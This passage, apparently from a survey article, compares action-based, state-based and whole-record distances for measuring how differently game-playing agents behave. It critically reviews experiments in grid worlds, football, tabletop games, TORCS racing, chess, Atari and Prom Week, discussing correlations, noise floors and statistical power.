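### Doorways, unreachable cells and randomness

Kanervisto and colleagues built similar cases in five-by-five grid worlds. In each, they compared two agents by their average score, their actions in every non-wall cell, and the share of time they spent in each cell over 10,000 games.

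In the doorway grid, a single action determines whether an agent gets to the other side. The two policies are almost the same, but one agent never gets through, so the action distance is small and the state distance is large. In another grid, the agents act identically wherever they can go and differently in cells they can never reach, so the action distance is large even though their games are the same.

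The remaining case adds randomness to the movement. As the randomness increases, both agents end up wandering at random and their state distance shrinks. Their action distance does not change, because they still choose different actions.

Kanervisto and colleagues conclude that action-based measures are unreliable as a general description of behaviour, but the three cases have different causes. The unreachable cells are a problem only because the average includes cells that nobody visits. Weighting cells by visits, as the divergence identity does, removes the problem. The doorway is a problem for any average over states, weighted or not. It is not a problem for a distance between whole records, because these differ completely once the agents take different paths.

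If movement in the random grid were entirely random, a log of the agents' positions would contain no information about their policies. A log of the actions they *chose* would still distinguish them, and the identity would still hold exactly. Kanervisto and colleagues describe the two agents as behaving the same, which is true only if behaviour means where they go.

### Distances between states

State-visit measures have a weakness too, because they do not account for how far apart two states are. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with routes across their five-by-five grid, two of which run close to the upper edge while a third lies further away. If none of the routes share any cells between the start and the goal, a state-visit measure gives the same distance for every pair, even though a person would say the two upper routes are more alike.

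They propose measuring the distance between the states themselves:

D(A, B) = average of g(d(s, s′)) over pairs of states

Each pair consists of one state s from A's games and one state s′ from B's. The function d measures how far apart the two states are, and g is any increasing function of that distance. The definition allows different pairings, and choosing the one with the smallest average distance gives the Wasserstein distance.

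The table below applies more measures to the earlier comparison of two diagonal routes and an edge route. A person would expect the second number in each row to be larger than the first.

| Measure | Two diagonal routes | A diagonal route and the edge route |
|---|---|---|
| *Based on actions* | | |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, first version | 0.69 | 0.69 |
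| Jensen-Shannon divergence, second version, and Wasserstein distance | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Euclidean distance | 2.65 | 1 |
| *Based on distances between states* | | |
| Euclidean distance | 2.83 | 4.90 |
| Wasserstein distance | 5.7 | 11.3 |

Only the last two rows match that expectation. The value 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, the maximum for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Complete records have the same limitation. If two agents each follow a fixed route and the routes differ at all, they never produce the same record, so the distance between their records is at its maximum whether the routes are one cell apart or on opposite sides of the grid.

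Fu and colleagues also describe a more realistic version of the no-effect case. In a football simulation, a player far behind the attack can press any button without affecting the game. An action-based measure can report a large difference between two teams that differ only in what this player presses. If a training method uses such a measure to reward teams for being different, they can earn the reward without learning a new strategy.

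Fu and colleagues tested this by adding the players' actions to a state-based measure during training. They trained four teams in each run and counted the distinct passing strategies that emerged. In a small scenario with three attackers, the average was 3.0 with or without the actions. In two scenarios with eleven players a side, adding the actions reduced the average from 3.3 to 2.3 in one and from 2.7 to 1.0 in the other. The numbers are small, but the drop in the larger scenarios fits the explanation, because larger teams have more idle players.

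Actions were less misleading when every unit took part. In two combat scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft, the states of agents trained with a method based on action differences varied almost as widely as those of agents trained with state-based methods.

State measures can also be misleading. Fu and colleagues first tried to measure variety in football by how widely the visited states were spread. Four teams that always passed to the same player scored 0.0397, higher than the 0.0378 for four teams with different passing routes. The score depended heavily on where the players stood when they shot, and an extra pass between nearby players barely affected it. They ended up comparing the order in which players received the ball, which worked because they had already decided that passing was what mattered.

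### Which distance is right?

One answer is that the policy is what matters, because it describes what an agent *would* do if the opponents or the rules changed and states that never came up became common. If a new version of the two-room game gave the actions inside the rooms an effect, the second pair of agents would immediately start to behave differently, although their earlier state records were identical.

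The other answer is that behaviour consists of the effects of an agent's actions. Kanervisto and colleagues argue that we cannot tell whether a difference in actions is meaningful without knowing how the game responds. Fu and colleagues similarly point out that states result from actions, so a measure based on states still reflects the differences in action that have an effect. For example, if a footballer in a game stays idle whichever buttons the agent presses, varying the buttons does not give a game designer opponents with more varied strategies.

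Neither comparing actions nor comparing visited states is best for every purpose, and one of Kanervisto and colleagues' own experiments favours comparing actions. They trained agents in a grid with many directions of movement. In each cell, one direction was correct and the others either did nothing or restarted the game. To keep training stable, they limited how much the policy could change in each update. They had designed the grid to resemble the doorway case, where action distances are supposed to fail, but limiting the change in actions worked best. Limiting the change in visited states was still better than no limit.

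One likely reason is that they limited the largest change in any state, which always accounts for changes at a doorway, while an average can hide them. Unlike a state-based limit, this limit also does not require new games after every update.

Some measures fall between the two answers. Comparing the probabilities of the next state, as Zhang and colleagues did, would reduce the policy distance of the second two-room pair from 0.909 to 0. The first pair would stay at 0.073, because the choice of room would still be only one of the 11 decisions averaged.

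The policy distance is better for predicting how agents will act in new conditions, as long as it covers the states those conditions will produce, which old records may not contain. A distance between states is often enough for describing how differently the agents played past games, provided that the log contains the features that matter and there is a sensible way to measure how far apart two states are.

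## The direct test in six tabletop games

Policy distance and the distance between records can rank the same pairs of agents in opposite orders, so only an experiment can show how well the two distances agree for ordinary agents. Nguyen and colleagues ran one in August 2025, using six tabletop games. For each game, they measured both distances for every pair of five agents and calculated the correlation. All six correlations were positive, but most are not strong evidence because each came from only five agents.

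### How the experiment worked

Four of the games had four players: 7 Wonders, Dominion, Sea Salt and Paper, and Can't Stop. In Dominion, players buy cards to build a deck. In Sea Salt and Paper, they collect sets of cards and choose when to end the round. The other two games, Connect4 (on an eight-by-eight grid) and Dots and Boxes, had two players.

The five agents were a random player, a one-step look-ahead agent and three versions of Monte Carlo tree search. One version used the same settings in every game, with 64 milliseconds per decision. An automatic search tuned the settings of the other two for each game, one for 64 milliseconds and the other for 128. Each agent played 500 games against copies of itself, so the records reflect its play in every seat.

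Nguyen and colleagues measured the distance between two agents' records as the Jensen-Shannon distance between their JSON-Bag prototypes. An agent's prototype holds the average share of each token in its games. They measured policy distance as the average Jensen-Shannon distance between the agents' action probabilities in states reached by random play. They estimated these probabilities from 100 sampled moves per state for the random and one-step agents, and from visit counts for the tree-search agents. Sampling adds avoidable noise for the random agent, because its exact policy is known. Nine of the ten pairs include a tree-search agent, so nearly all the policy distances depend on how well visit counts represent a policy.

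The table gives the Pearson correlation between the two distances, which is 1 when the ten pairs lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. It also shows how often two classifiers identified the right agent from a single new game, with half the games used for training and half for testing. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Game | Correlation between the distances | Accuracy, nearest prototype | Accuracy, random forest |
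|---|---|---|---|
| Can't Stop | 0.969 | 0.493 | 0.548 |
| 7 Wonders | 0.882 | 0.742 | 0.785 |
| Dots and Boxes | 0.813 | 0.509 | 0.716 |
| Dominion | 0.773 | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| Sea Salt and Paper | 0.624 | 0.718 | 0.726 |
| Connect4 | 0.623 | 0.644 | 0.868 |

### Two algorithms that play alike

The most persuasive result comes from two agents in Dots and Boxes: the 64-millisecond tree search with settings chosen for that game, and the one-step agent. They are different algorithms, but neither JSON-Bag nor a set of hand-made features could distinguish their games. Of the ten pairs, this one had the smallest distance between records and the smallest policy distance. When the two agents played 200 games against each other, each won about half.

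The search's settings limited its tree to three moves ahead, which may partly explain the similarity. Another reason may be that the score alone is enough for strong play in Dots and Boxes, as Nguyen and Perez-Liebana later suggested. They built one-step agents that chose moves by how closely the game so far resembled the records of past winners, and these agents lost heavily there to a one-step agent that looked only at the score. If the score is enough, a deeper search may often choose the same move as a one-step agent.

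The equal win rates add little evidence, because agents of the same strength can play differently. The agreement between the two distances is better evidence, especially since the two policies came from different estimation methods. But if the distances were unrelated, the same pair would still be closest on both about one time in ten.

This pair also shows why low identification accuracy is not always a failure. If two of five agents play identically, even a perfect classifier can only guess between them, so its accuracy cannot exceed 80%.

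### Why Can't Stop has the highest correlation and the lowest accuracy

Can't Stop has the highest correlation of the six games and the lowest nearest-prototype accuracy. This is possible because the correlation depends on averages over hundreds of games, while the classifier has to identify an agent from a single game.

Suppose a cautious player needs 12 turns on average to finish a game and a bold player needs 10, with a standard deviation of 5 turns for both. Over 250 games, each average has a standard error of only 0.3 turns, so the difference between the players is clear. But someone who saw one game and guessed "cautious" whenever it lasted more than 11 turns would be right only about 58% of the time.

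To test how much the dice affect a record, Nguyen and colleagues also had a single tree-search agent play games from four fixed random seeds, which determine the sequence of random numbers the game uses. In Can't Stop, matching records to the nearest prototype identified the seed 92% of the time, compared with 49% for identifying the agent.

Changes to the rules were also easy to detect in every game except 7 Wonders. When the same agent played under four sets of rules, accuracy was 55% in 7 Wonders and at least 97% in every other game. The rule sets for 7 Wonders differed only in the price of buying resources from neighbours.

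In Connect4, the random forest did much better than the nearest prototype. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which can use several tokens together, whereas the distance between prototypes adds up the differences one token at a time. The Connect4 bags therefore contain information about the agents that the distance does not use. This may partly explain the low correlation in Connect4, but the Dots and Boxes bags also contain such information, and the correlation there was higher.

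Using only the most informative tokens might raise the low correlations between the distances. Nguyen and Perez-Liebana tested this kind of token selection for choosing moves, with scores ranging from −1 for losing every game to 1 for winning every game. Keeping only the tokens that best predicted the winner raised their agent's score from 0.23 to 0.98 in Dominion, but only from 0.53 to 0.63 in Connect4 and from −0.80 to −0.72 in Sea Salt and Paper. The last two games have the lowest correlations between the distances, so token selection might not raise those correlations much either.

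### How much ten pairs can show

Ten pairs leave a wide margin of error even if we treat them as independent. The usual method transforms the correlation r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n pairs. With ten pairs, this gives the following 95% intervals:

| Game | Correlation | 95% interval if the pairs were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Can't Stop | 0.969 | 0.87 to 0.99 |
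| 7 Wonders | 0.882 | 0.57 to 0.97 |
| Dots and Boxes | 0.813 | 0.38 to 0.95 |
| Dominion | 0.773 | 0.28 to 0.94 |
| Sea Salt and Paper | 0.624 | −0.01 to 0.90 |
| Connect4 | 0.623 | −0.01 to 0.90 |

The intervals all overlap, so there isn't much point in theorising about why one game ranks above another.

The pairs are not independent either. Each agent belongs to four of the ten pairs, so one unusual agent affects four points. The *Mantel permutation test* is designed for this problem. It keeps one table of distances fixed, shuffles the agents' names in the other, and recalculates the correlation after each shuffle. Shuffling names keeps each agent's four distances together. The p-value is the share of all possible orderings, including the original, that give a correlation at least as high as the observed one.

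Five names have 5! = 120 orderings, so the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/120, or 0.008. It can be much larger even when the correlation is perfect. Suppose that, on both measures, one agent is equally far from the other four, and those four are all equally close to one another. The correlation is then exactly 1, but all 24 orderings that leave the unusual agent in place also give 1, so the p-value is 24/120, or 0.2. If the agents instead form a group of two and a group of three, the p-value is 0.1.

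In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) compare tables of distances between patterns of brain activity. They recommend at least seven items for a test of this kind, and their software requires 20.

Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos (2023), in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association*, simulated pairs of distance tables with a known correlation of 0.5. A one-tailed Mantel test detected the correlation 24% of the time with five objects and 96% with ten. The figure for ten is probably optimistic for game-playing agents, because these simulations set the correlation directly on the distances. When Quilodrán and colleagues instead gave the objects two correlated properties and calculated distances from those, the test found a relationship only 15% of the time with ten objects and 49% with 25. The correlation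 between the distances was also much weaker in that case, which made it harder to detect.

Nguyen and colleagues report no permutation test for any of the games. Their strongest statistical evidence is that all six correlations are positive. If each sign were an independent coin toss, the chance of this would be 1 in 64. But the same five kinds of agent played every game, so a single unusual agent could have produced all six results.

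### The random agent

The random player is the obvious candidate. Its policy distance from another agent depends mostly on how strongly that agent favors some moves over others, and hardly at all on which moves it favors. In a Connect4 position with eight open columns, any agent that always plays the same column is at a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.85 from random play, whichever column it chooses. Games between random players are also likely to look different from games between agents trying to win.

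One such agent can create a strong correlation by itself. In this invented example, A, B, C and D are four competent agents:

| Pair | Policy distance | Distance between records |
|---|---|---|
| Random and each of the others (four pairs) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B and C | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A and C | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A and D | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B and D | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C and D | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The correlation is 0.90 over all ten pairs but exactly 0 among the four competent agents, so using the 0.90 figure to group competent players by style would be a mistake.

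It is unclear whether this happened in the real experiment, because Nguyen and colleagues plot all ten pairs for each game but report no correlation without the random agent. Their classification results offer only indirect evidence. In every game except Connect4 and Dots and Boxes, JSON-Bag separated the tree-search agents from the random and one-step agents almost perfectly, but was less able to tell the tree-search agents from one another. If this split alone explained the correlations, we would expect a high correlation in Sea Salt and Paper, which has the split, and a low one in Dots and Boxes, which does not. The reverse is true. However, the random agent could still be far from all the others in Dots and Boxes, and that alone might produce the high correlation there.

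Removing the random agent from the existing data would leave only six pairs, too few to estimate the correlation precisely. A correlation of 0.62 among six independent pairs has a 95% interval from −0.38 to 0.95.

### The noise floor

Two batches of games by the same agent are never exactly alike, so the measured distance between them is above zero. This distance is the *noise floor*. A distance between two agents is evidence of a difference only if it is clearly larger than the noise floor.

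Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, calculate the size of this effect for word counts. The Jensen-Shannon divergence equals the entropy of the average distribution minus the average of the two separate entropies, where entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. A small sample misses some rare words and so looks less spread out than its source. With V different words in a sample of N, the estimated entropy is too low by about V/(2N). The average of two samples draws on twice as many words, so its error is only half as large. The errors therefore do not cancel, and the estimated divergence is too high by:

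V/(2N) − V/(4N) = V/(4N)

This is in natural units, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. For example, if two batches by the same agent each contain 100,000 tokens of 1,000 kinds, the expected divergence is 0.0036 bits, and its square root gives a distance of about 0.06. Halving that distance takes four times as much data.

The real floor for JSON-Bag is probably much higher, because the formula assumes each token is an independent draw. A disc in Connect4 stays on the board, so one early move adds the same tokens to every later state. The number of games is therefore a better guide to the amount of evidence than the number of tokens.

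The error shrinks more slowly if larger samples keep adding new, rare kinds of token, because V then grows along with N. Gerlach and colleagues show that this happens with words, whose frequencies fall off as a power of their rank. If the frequency falls with the square of the rank, four times as much data only halves the divergence, which reduces the distance by 29%. The same may happen with some game logs, for example if they contain many different scores that each occur only a few times.

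Nguyen and colleagues do not report the distance between two batches of games by the same agent, so we cannot say how far any of their distances is above this floor. The floor tends to be higher for agents whose games vary more. If random play gives the most varied games, sampling error adds most to the distances between the random agent and the others, which may already be the largest.

The study does report how accuracy depends on the number of games behind each prototype. For all but the last column, the figures are averages over 20 trials:

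| Game | 3 games | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion | 0.906 | 0.919 | 0.935 | 0.936 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| 7 Wonders | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.663 | 0.691 | 0.708 | 0.742 |
| Sea Salt and Paper | 0.582 | 0.612 | 0.644 | 0.676 | 0.685 | 0.718 |
| Connect4 | 0.530 | 0.562 | 0.585 | 0.611 | 0.630 | 0.644 |
| Can't Stop | 0.435 | 0.457 | 0.458 | 0.474 | 0.469 | 0.493 |
| Dots and Boxes | 0.280 | 0.304 | 0.344 | 0.390 | 0.427 | 0.509 |

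Three games per agent are nearly enough for classification in Dominion, while accuracy in Dots and Boxes is still rising after 40. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a few games can give a good estimate of how new an agent's play is, which would save time when searching for agents with varied styles. The results do not quite support this, because a classifier only needs the right prototype to be the nearest, which can happen even when all the measured distances are far too large.

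The noise floor falls with the square root of the number of games, so it is roughly nine times as high for batches of three games as for batches of 250. With three games, a copy of an existing agent could easily look new, so a search for varied agents would need to compare each candidate's distance with the floor for batches of the same size.

### A stronger test

A better experiment would use at least ten agents of similar strength and leave out random play. The agents could be copies of a single tree-search program, each given a different small bonus, for example for finishing quickly or for blocking opponents. The correlation would then depend on differences in style rather than on the gap between competent and random play. Ten agents give 45 pairs and 3.6 million orderings of their names.

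The reference states should come from the agents' own games, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest. Repeated searches could also replace the visit counts. At 64 milliseconds per search, 100 searches in each of 1,000 states take about 1.8 hours per agent, which is practical for ten agents.

Nili and colleagues recommend correlating the *ranks* of the distances, because there is rarely a good reason to expect a straight-line relationship. That applies here too. But ranking does not remove the effect of an unusual agent. In the invented example above, the rank correlation is still 0.80. Repeating the calculation with each agent left out in turn is more informative.

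The test should also divide each agent's games into three separate batches. One would supply the reference states and the other two the distances between records, so that a chance run of unusual games could not affect both kinds of distance. Comparing an agent's two record batches gives its noise floor. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (Shade and Altmann, 2023) uses a convenient summary for this kind of comparison, the probability that two texts from the same group are closer than two from different groups. A measure that cannot distinguish the groups scores 0.5. A distance based only on which words occur scored 0.80 when books were grouped by author and 0.60 when they were grouped by period.

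The batches should be about the same size. If one text is longer than the other, that word-occurrence distance has a floor above zero however long both become, because the longer text always contains more rare words. Shade and Altmann show that the Jensen-Shannon divergence does not have this problem for ordinary word counts, since its error shrinks to zero as both texts grow.

Separate batches also let us remove the upward error instead of only measuring it. Suppose two agents have the same true share of some token, but the first agent's share happens to be 0.03 higher in the first pair of batches and 0.03 lower in the second. Squaring each difference gives 0.0009 both times, which looks like a real gap. Multiplying the two differences gives −0.0009, and such products average to zero over many batches. Nili and colleagues apply the same principle to brain activity, using a measure that can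 be negative and is centred on zero when there is no true difference.

Finally, two batches let us estimate the highest correlation we could expect. If the record distances from one set of batches correlate at only 0.7 with those from the other, even a perfect policy distance should correlate with them at only about √0.7, or 0.84. Without this ceiling, we cannot tell whether the 0.62 in Connect4 reflects a poor measure or too few games. Nguyen and Perez-Liebana's follow-up in August 2026 used JSON-Bag to choose moves and did not repeat the comparison with policy distance.

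## Tests against other standards

Checking a trajectory measure against policy distance requires access to the agents, so researchers have more often used other standards. They have varied an agent's settings and checked whether the distances change with them, tried to identify players from their games, compared distances with differences in score, asked a person to rate how different two games are, and changed the training to see whether agents' games become more alike. The same measure can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

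### Racing drivers with known settings

Lin and colleagues tested five measures on 25 computer drivers for the racing game TORCS. The drivers combined five target speeds, from 60 to 80, with five levels of random noise in their actions, from 0 to 4. These settings already put the drivers in order, so nobody has to judge which ones are alike. For example, a driver with a target speed of 60 should be closer to one with 65 than to one with 80.

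The drivers can be arranged in a grid, with a column for each speed and a row for each noise level. Lin and colleagues took the driver in one corner (speed 60, noise 0) and measured its similarity to every driver in the grid, including a second batch of its own driving. Each batch had 512 decisions, and they averaged the results over 100 random draws. A row or column counts as correct if similarity falls at every step away from the corner driver's setting, and the score is the number of correct rows and columns, with a maximum of 10. They repeated the test with the driver in the middle of the grid (speed 70, noise 2), where similarity has to fall in both directions.

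| Measure | Corner driver | Middle driver |
|---|---|---|
| Playstyle Distance, one set of states | 3 | 2 |
| Playstyle Distance, three sets of states | 5 | 2 |
| Overlap in states visited, ignoring actions | 5 | 1 |
| Playstyle Similarity without the penalty for unshared states | 8 | 2 |
| Playstyle Similarity | 9 | 3 |
| Average for a random order | 0.08 | 0.5 |

The last row follows from counting the possible orders. The paper's summary gives 4 for Playstyle Distance with three sets of states, but its detailed values give 5.

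The rule is strict, because swapping two neighbours makes a whole row count as wrong. Playstyle Similarity failed only once for the corner driver, giving 0.0519 for speed 60 and 0.0533 for speed 65 at the same noise level. That gap is less than half the standard deviation of a single comparison. Playstyle Distance also got the big differences right. It put the fastest and noisiest driver three times as far from the corner driver (0.0132) as the corner driver's own second batch (0.0044).

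The noise floor is 0.0044. The driver at the next speed was only slightly further away, at 0.0048, and both distances varied by about 0.001 from draw to draw. If they varied independently, a single draw would put the right driver closer only about 60% of the time. The same calculation gives 96% for Playstyle Similarity.

All five measures did badly on the middle driver. Their correct results were all for rows, where speed varies, and none were for columns, where noise varies. Playstyle Distance with one set of states even put the middle driver closer to the noise-free driver at the same speed (0.0065) than to a second batch of its own driving (0.0069).

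Sampling error is a likely cause. Suppose two drivers aim for the same steering angle, but noise with standard deviations a and b shifts their actions. If each log has one action in a shared state, the gap between those actions has a standard deviation of √(a² + b²), which for any a is smallest when b is 0. A driver with a noise of 1 will therefore look closer to a noise-free driver, where the gap's standard deviation is 1, than to an equally noisy one, where it is 1.41.

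The same bias helps in the corner test. The corner driver has no noise, so noisier drivers should look further from it anyway. This makes the five correct columns for Playstyle Similarity weak evidence. The rows are better evidence, and Playstyle Similarity ordered the speeds correctly in four of five rows for the corner driver and three of five for the middle one.

### Identifying agents

A measure can identify agents well and still rank them in the wrong order, because identification only requires the nearest agent to be the correct one. On the same 25 drivers, Playstyle Distance with one set of states identified the right driver from 1,024 decisions 67% or 73% of the time, depending on the minimum number of visits it required per state. Guessing would be right 4% of the time.

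Playstyle Distance did even better in seven Atari games, each with 20 agents from four training methods. It identified 92% of batches in Pong and about 99% or more in the other six games, though two details make these numbers less impressive.

The Atari logs were short, so Lin and colleagues let the reference batch share some recorded moments with the batch to be identified. An agent will resemble itself if both batches include the same moments.

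Some agents are easy to identify without looking at states. When Lin and colleagues treated every screen as the same state, the measure could compare only how often agents used each action. It still identified every batch in Ms. Pac-Man and 99.9% in Q\*bert, but only 25% in Asterix and 33% in Breakout, so in those two games identification depended mostly on comparing agents' choices in matching states.

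Action counts also identified 81% of batches from 24 people playing another racing game, compared with 94% for the best version of Playstyle Distance. But the players had instructions to drive in a particular way, such as using or avoiding nitro boosts, so people playing as they liked might be harder to tell apart.

Playstyle Similarity ordered the racing drivers best, but it is not always the best measure for identification. Lin and colleagues saved ten versions of a program during its training on the puzzle game 2048, then tried to identify the version from a single game. Playstyle Distance was right 98.9% of the time, while Playstyle Similarity, which penalizes unshared states, was right 71.3% of the time.

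Identifying Go players accurately can take many games. Given 100 games from each of 200 human players and another 100 from each as a reference, the best measures reached 97% accuracy using only the first ten moves of each game. With five games in each set, the best accuracy was 24%, and with one it was 3%. Accuracy also depended on which states were used. Playstyle Distance with 65,536 states fell from 97% on the first ten moves to 50% on whole games.

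### Chess and Rocket League players

In 2021, McIlroy-Young and colleagues used their chess embedding to identify 578 players among 2,844 candidates, comparing 100 games by each unknown player with 100 reference games per candidate. The network had not been trained on these players' games. With the first 15 moves of each game removed, the embedding identified the right player 86% of the time, compared with 24% for a baseline that used only the next five moves.

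On complete games, the embedding identified players with 98% accuracy, but the same baseline, now using the first five moves, reached 93%. Most of the information that identifies a player in a complete game is therefore already in the opening, which many players memorise. High accuracy on complete games is weak evidence of how differently people play once they are past the moves they memorised.

Accuracy was 93% among players with ratings close to 1900, so skill alone does not explain the 86%. Strong players were much harder to identify. Among 2,157 highly ranked players, the embedding identified 31%, compared with 4% for the baseline.

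Omi and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2025. Their chess model identified 10,000 players among 47,864 candidates with 94.4% accuracy, again from 100 games each. The model had trained on all of these players. Accuracy was 87.6% when it identified 10,000 players it had not trained on among the same 10,000 candidates. In Rocket League, the researchers identified 1,000 players among 2,000 with 86.7% accuracy, using 100 five-minute games, or more than eight hours of play per person.

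These chess results probably include the openings. Omi and colleagues list an accuracy of 98% for an older method that trains a separate model for each of 400 players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues report only 55% for that method on the same players with the first 15 moves of each game removed. The 94.4% should therefore be compared with the 98%, not with the 86%.

None of this shows that the *distances* between players are meaningful, since changing the opening can affect distances in the chess embedding as much as changing the player.

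Omi and colleagues offer some evidence about distances between style vectors. They combined two players' games, trained a vector on the mixture, and found that it was close to the average of the two players' own vectors. They also took 100 pairs of weaker and stronger chess players, moved gradually from the weaker player's vector to the stronger player's, and simulated 1,000 games against the stronger player at each step. The win rate rose roughly in a straight line, so vectors between two players produce play of intermediate strength. But this doesn't show whether pairs of players with more distant vectors also differ more in how they play.

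### Differences in score

Kanervisto and colleagues tested policy supervectors against agents' scores. For each of five simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, they trained an agent three times. They saved 100 versions of the agent per training run, which gives 4,950 pairs in each run. They then correlated the distance between two versions' visited states with the difference in their average scores.

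Distances based on a single normal distribution, or on a network trained to recognise each agent's states, correlated with differences in score but needed many games to become stable. Supervectors were more stable with few games. The method that compresses whole games into vectors performed poorly.

If two agents' average scores clearly differ, they must be behaving differently, but agents can also earn equal scores in different ways. A measure that correctly gave such agents a large distance would do worse when tested against score differences. The score difference itself would correlate perfectly, even though it can't distinguish agents that earn equal scores in different ways.

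A correlation with score is also easy to get when the versions all come from a single training run, because early versions are mostly bad and later ones mostly good. Anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with score. Even the number of training updates between two versions would probably correlate fairly well with the difference in their scores.

The stability results make the distances look more stable than they would with new games, because the samples being compared share games. Kanervisto and colleagues stored 200 games per version and drew samples of 10, 25, 50 and 100 from them, three times each. They treated the distances from one sample of 100 games as the truth and measured how much the distances from the other samples differed. On average, half the games in every other sample were also in that reference sample. The researchers also chose to use 64 components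 for the supervectors because that number gave the most stable results overall in this same experiment, although between one and four components were more stable in some tasks.

Even with separate games, stability would only show that a measure gives the same answer twice. It could be the same wrong answer.

### A designer's ratings

Judging whether two games *seem* different requires a human standard. Osborn and colleagues asked one of the designers of *Prom Week* to rate recorded games from a single level. In each of 25 trials, the designer read six games chosen at random from 3,186 and rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much five of them each differed in strategy from the sixth. Osborn and colleagues rescaled the 125 ratings to run from 0 to 1 and calculated each measure's root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the measure's values and the ratings.

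They also had the designer rate how unusual each game was within a set of ten, and how varied each set was overall.

| Measure | Difference from a reference game | Unusual games | Variety of a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamalyzer, encoded by purpose | 0.208 | 0.279 | 0.189 |
| Counts of purpose and characters | 0.219 | 0.292 | 0.173 |
| Counts of single actions | 0.236 | 0.304 | 0.242 |
| Gamalyzer, encoded as "move" | 0.287 | 0.326 | 0.290 |
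| Final states | 0.592 | 0.557 | 0.576 |

Gamalyzer's best encoding did only slightly better than the simple counts, and it did worse than one of them on variety. On the main task, its lead over the better count was 0.011, less than a tenth of one point on the designer's scale. Osborn and colleagues tuned the measures on the same ratings they used to test them, so a lead this small could easily disappear with new ratings.

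The tuned settings used single actions rather than longer runs of actions and, for the better encoding, the widest possible warp window, which lets Gamalyzer match events far apart in time. Both settings suggest that the order of moves mattered little to the designer, who found this surprising.

The test may have favoured some measures. The designer read each game as a list of sentences giving the characters involved and the purpose of each action. The two most accurate measures on the main task both use this same information. The final-state measure instead uses the strength of the characters' relationships at the end of the game, which the designer had to imagine.

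That measure is also less bad than its error of 0.592 suggests, because its values were too low by about 0.5 on average. The squared error is the square of this average difference plus the variance of the differences, so adding 0.5 to every value would reduce the error to about √(0.592² − 0.5²), or 0.32, which is still the worst result. If the designer's ratings were spread evenly over the scale, always guessing the middle would give an error of 0.33. Osborn and colleagues do not report how spread out the ratings were, so it is hard to say how much better than guessing the other measures are.

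They argue that with one person using a seven-point scale, no measure's error could get much below 1/7, or 0.143. But rounding to the nearest point causes an error of only about 0.05. A floor of 0.143 is plausible if the designer's judgement typically varies by almost a full point, but nobody asked the designer to rate the same games twice. A second designer might also disagree with the first, in which case the best measure for one would not be the best for the other.

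### Changing the policies

The comparisons so far take agents as they are. A stronger test changes the policies deliberately and checks whether the records change with them.

Kanervisto and colleagues tested the supervector distance using a training method that limits how much action probabilities can change in each update. They varied the limit, saved 50 versions of the agent during training, and added up the distances between successive versions. In the spacecraft task, the total rose from 4.5 under the tightest limit to 22.9 under one of the loosest. Larger permitted changes in the policy led to larger changes in the states visited.

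The pattern was less regular in the pendulum and walking tasks, where the tightest limit produced a larger total than some looser ones. This may be partly an artefact of the measure. If the versions in a run all visit similar states, a mixture fitted to that run has narrow components, and dividing by their small variances makes small shifts look large.

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) covers 18 simulated control tasks, with ten training runs for each. The aim is for the ten resulting policies to agree even though the runs never exchange information.

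In this method, an agent in training estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action and chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), so a larger α makes the choice more random. Suppose two runs use the same α in state s, and their value estimates there differ by at most Δ. The paper proves that if α is at least Δ/κ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their policies in that state is at most 2κ nats.

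Δ can't be calculated within a single run because it requires estimates from other runs. Each run instead keeps two value estimates of its own and makes the policy more random where they disagree. This is a reasonable substitute because tasks with more early disagreement within runs also had more disagreement between runs (R² = 0.77).

With this method, the average divergence between policies from different runs fell about a hundredfold. This drop alone does not show that the policies favour more similar actions, because added randomness can also lower the divergence. For example, if two policies choose a force from normal distributions whose means are 1 apart, raising both standard deviations from 0.1 to 1 cuts the divergence a hundredfold, from 50 to 0.5, without moving the means.

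The recorded runs are therefore the more useful evidence. The step-by-step distance between the policies' actions also fell, and fell further when the constraint was stronger. More randomness alone would not produce this result, because it would push randomly drawn actions further apart and leave the most likely actions where they were.

Another possible explanation is that the method makes actions weaker, and weak actions are close together simply because they are small. The method pulls every policy towards choosing uniformly at random, which may also pull its average action towards the middle of the range. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the policies still performed well. The strongest constraint lowered the score by about 5% with one training algorithm and by more than 10% with the other.

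The study is good evidence that making policies more alike can make their recorded actions more alike. It offers much less evidence about *states*, only a picture of three runs of one running task, coloured by how far apart the simulated bodies were at each step. A comparison based on game logs that omit actions would depend on evidence about states.

### Different measures passed different tests

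These studies did not put a common set of measures through every test:

| Measure | Known settings | Identity | Score | Human ratings | Changed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playstyle Distance and Playstyle Similarity | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Chess and Rocket League embeddings | in part | yes | no | no | no |
| Policy supervectors | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Gamalyzer and event counts | no | no | no | yes | no |
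| Step-by-step action distance | no | no | no | no | yes |

Together, these tests show that game records often contain enough information to identify an agent, and that large differences in behaviour usually produce large distances. The tests do not show that twice the distance means twice the difference in behaviour, or even that the nearer of two similar agents is the more similar one. The racing results suggest that sampling error can reverse such close comparisons, especially when some agents behave more randomly than others.

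We also cannot conclude from these successes that trajectory measures work in general. Playstyle Similarity's success with racing speeds is little evidence about JSON-Bag, which uses different information from the log and has not been tested with graded settings.

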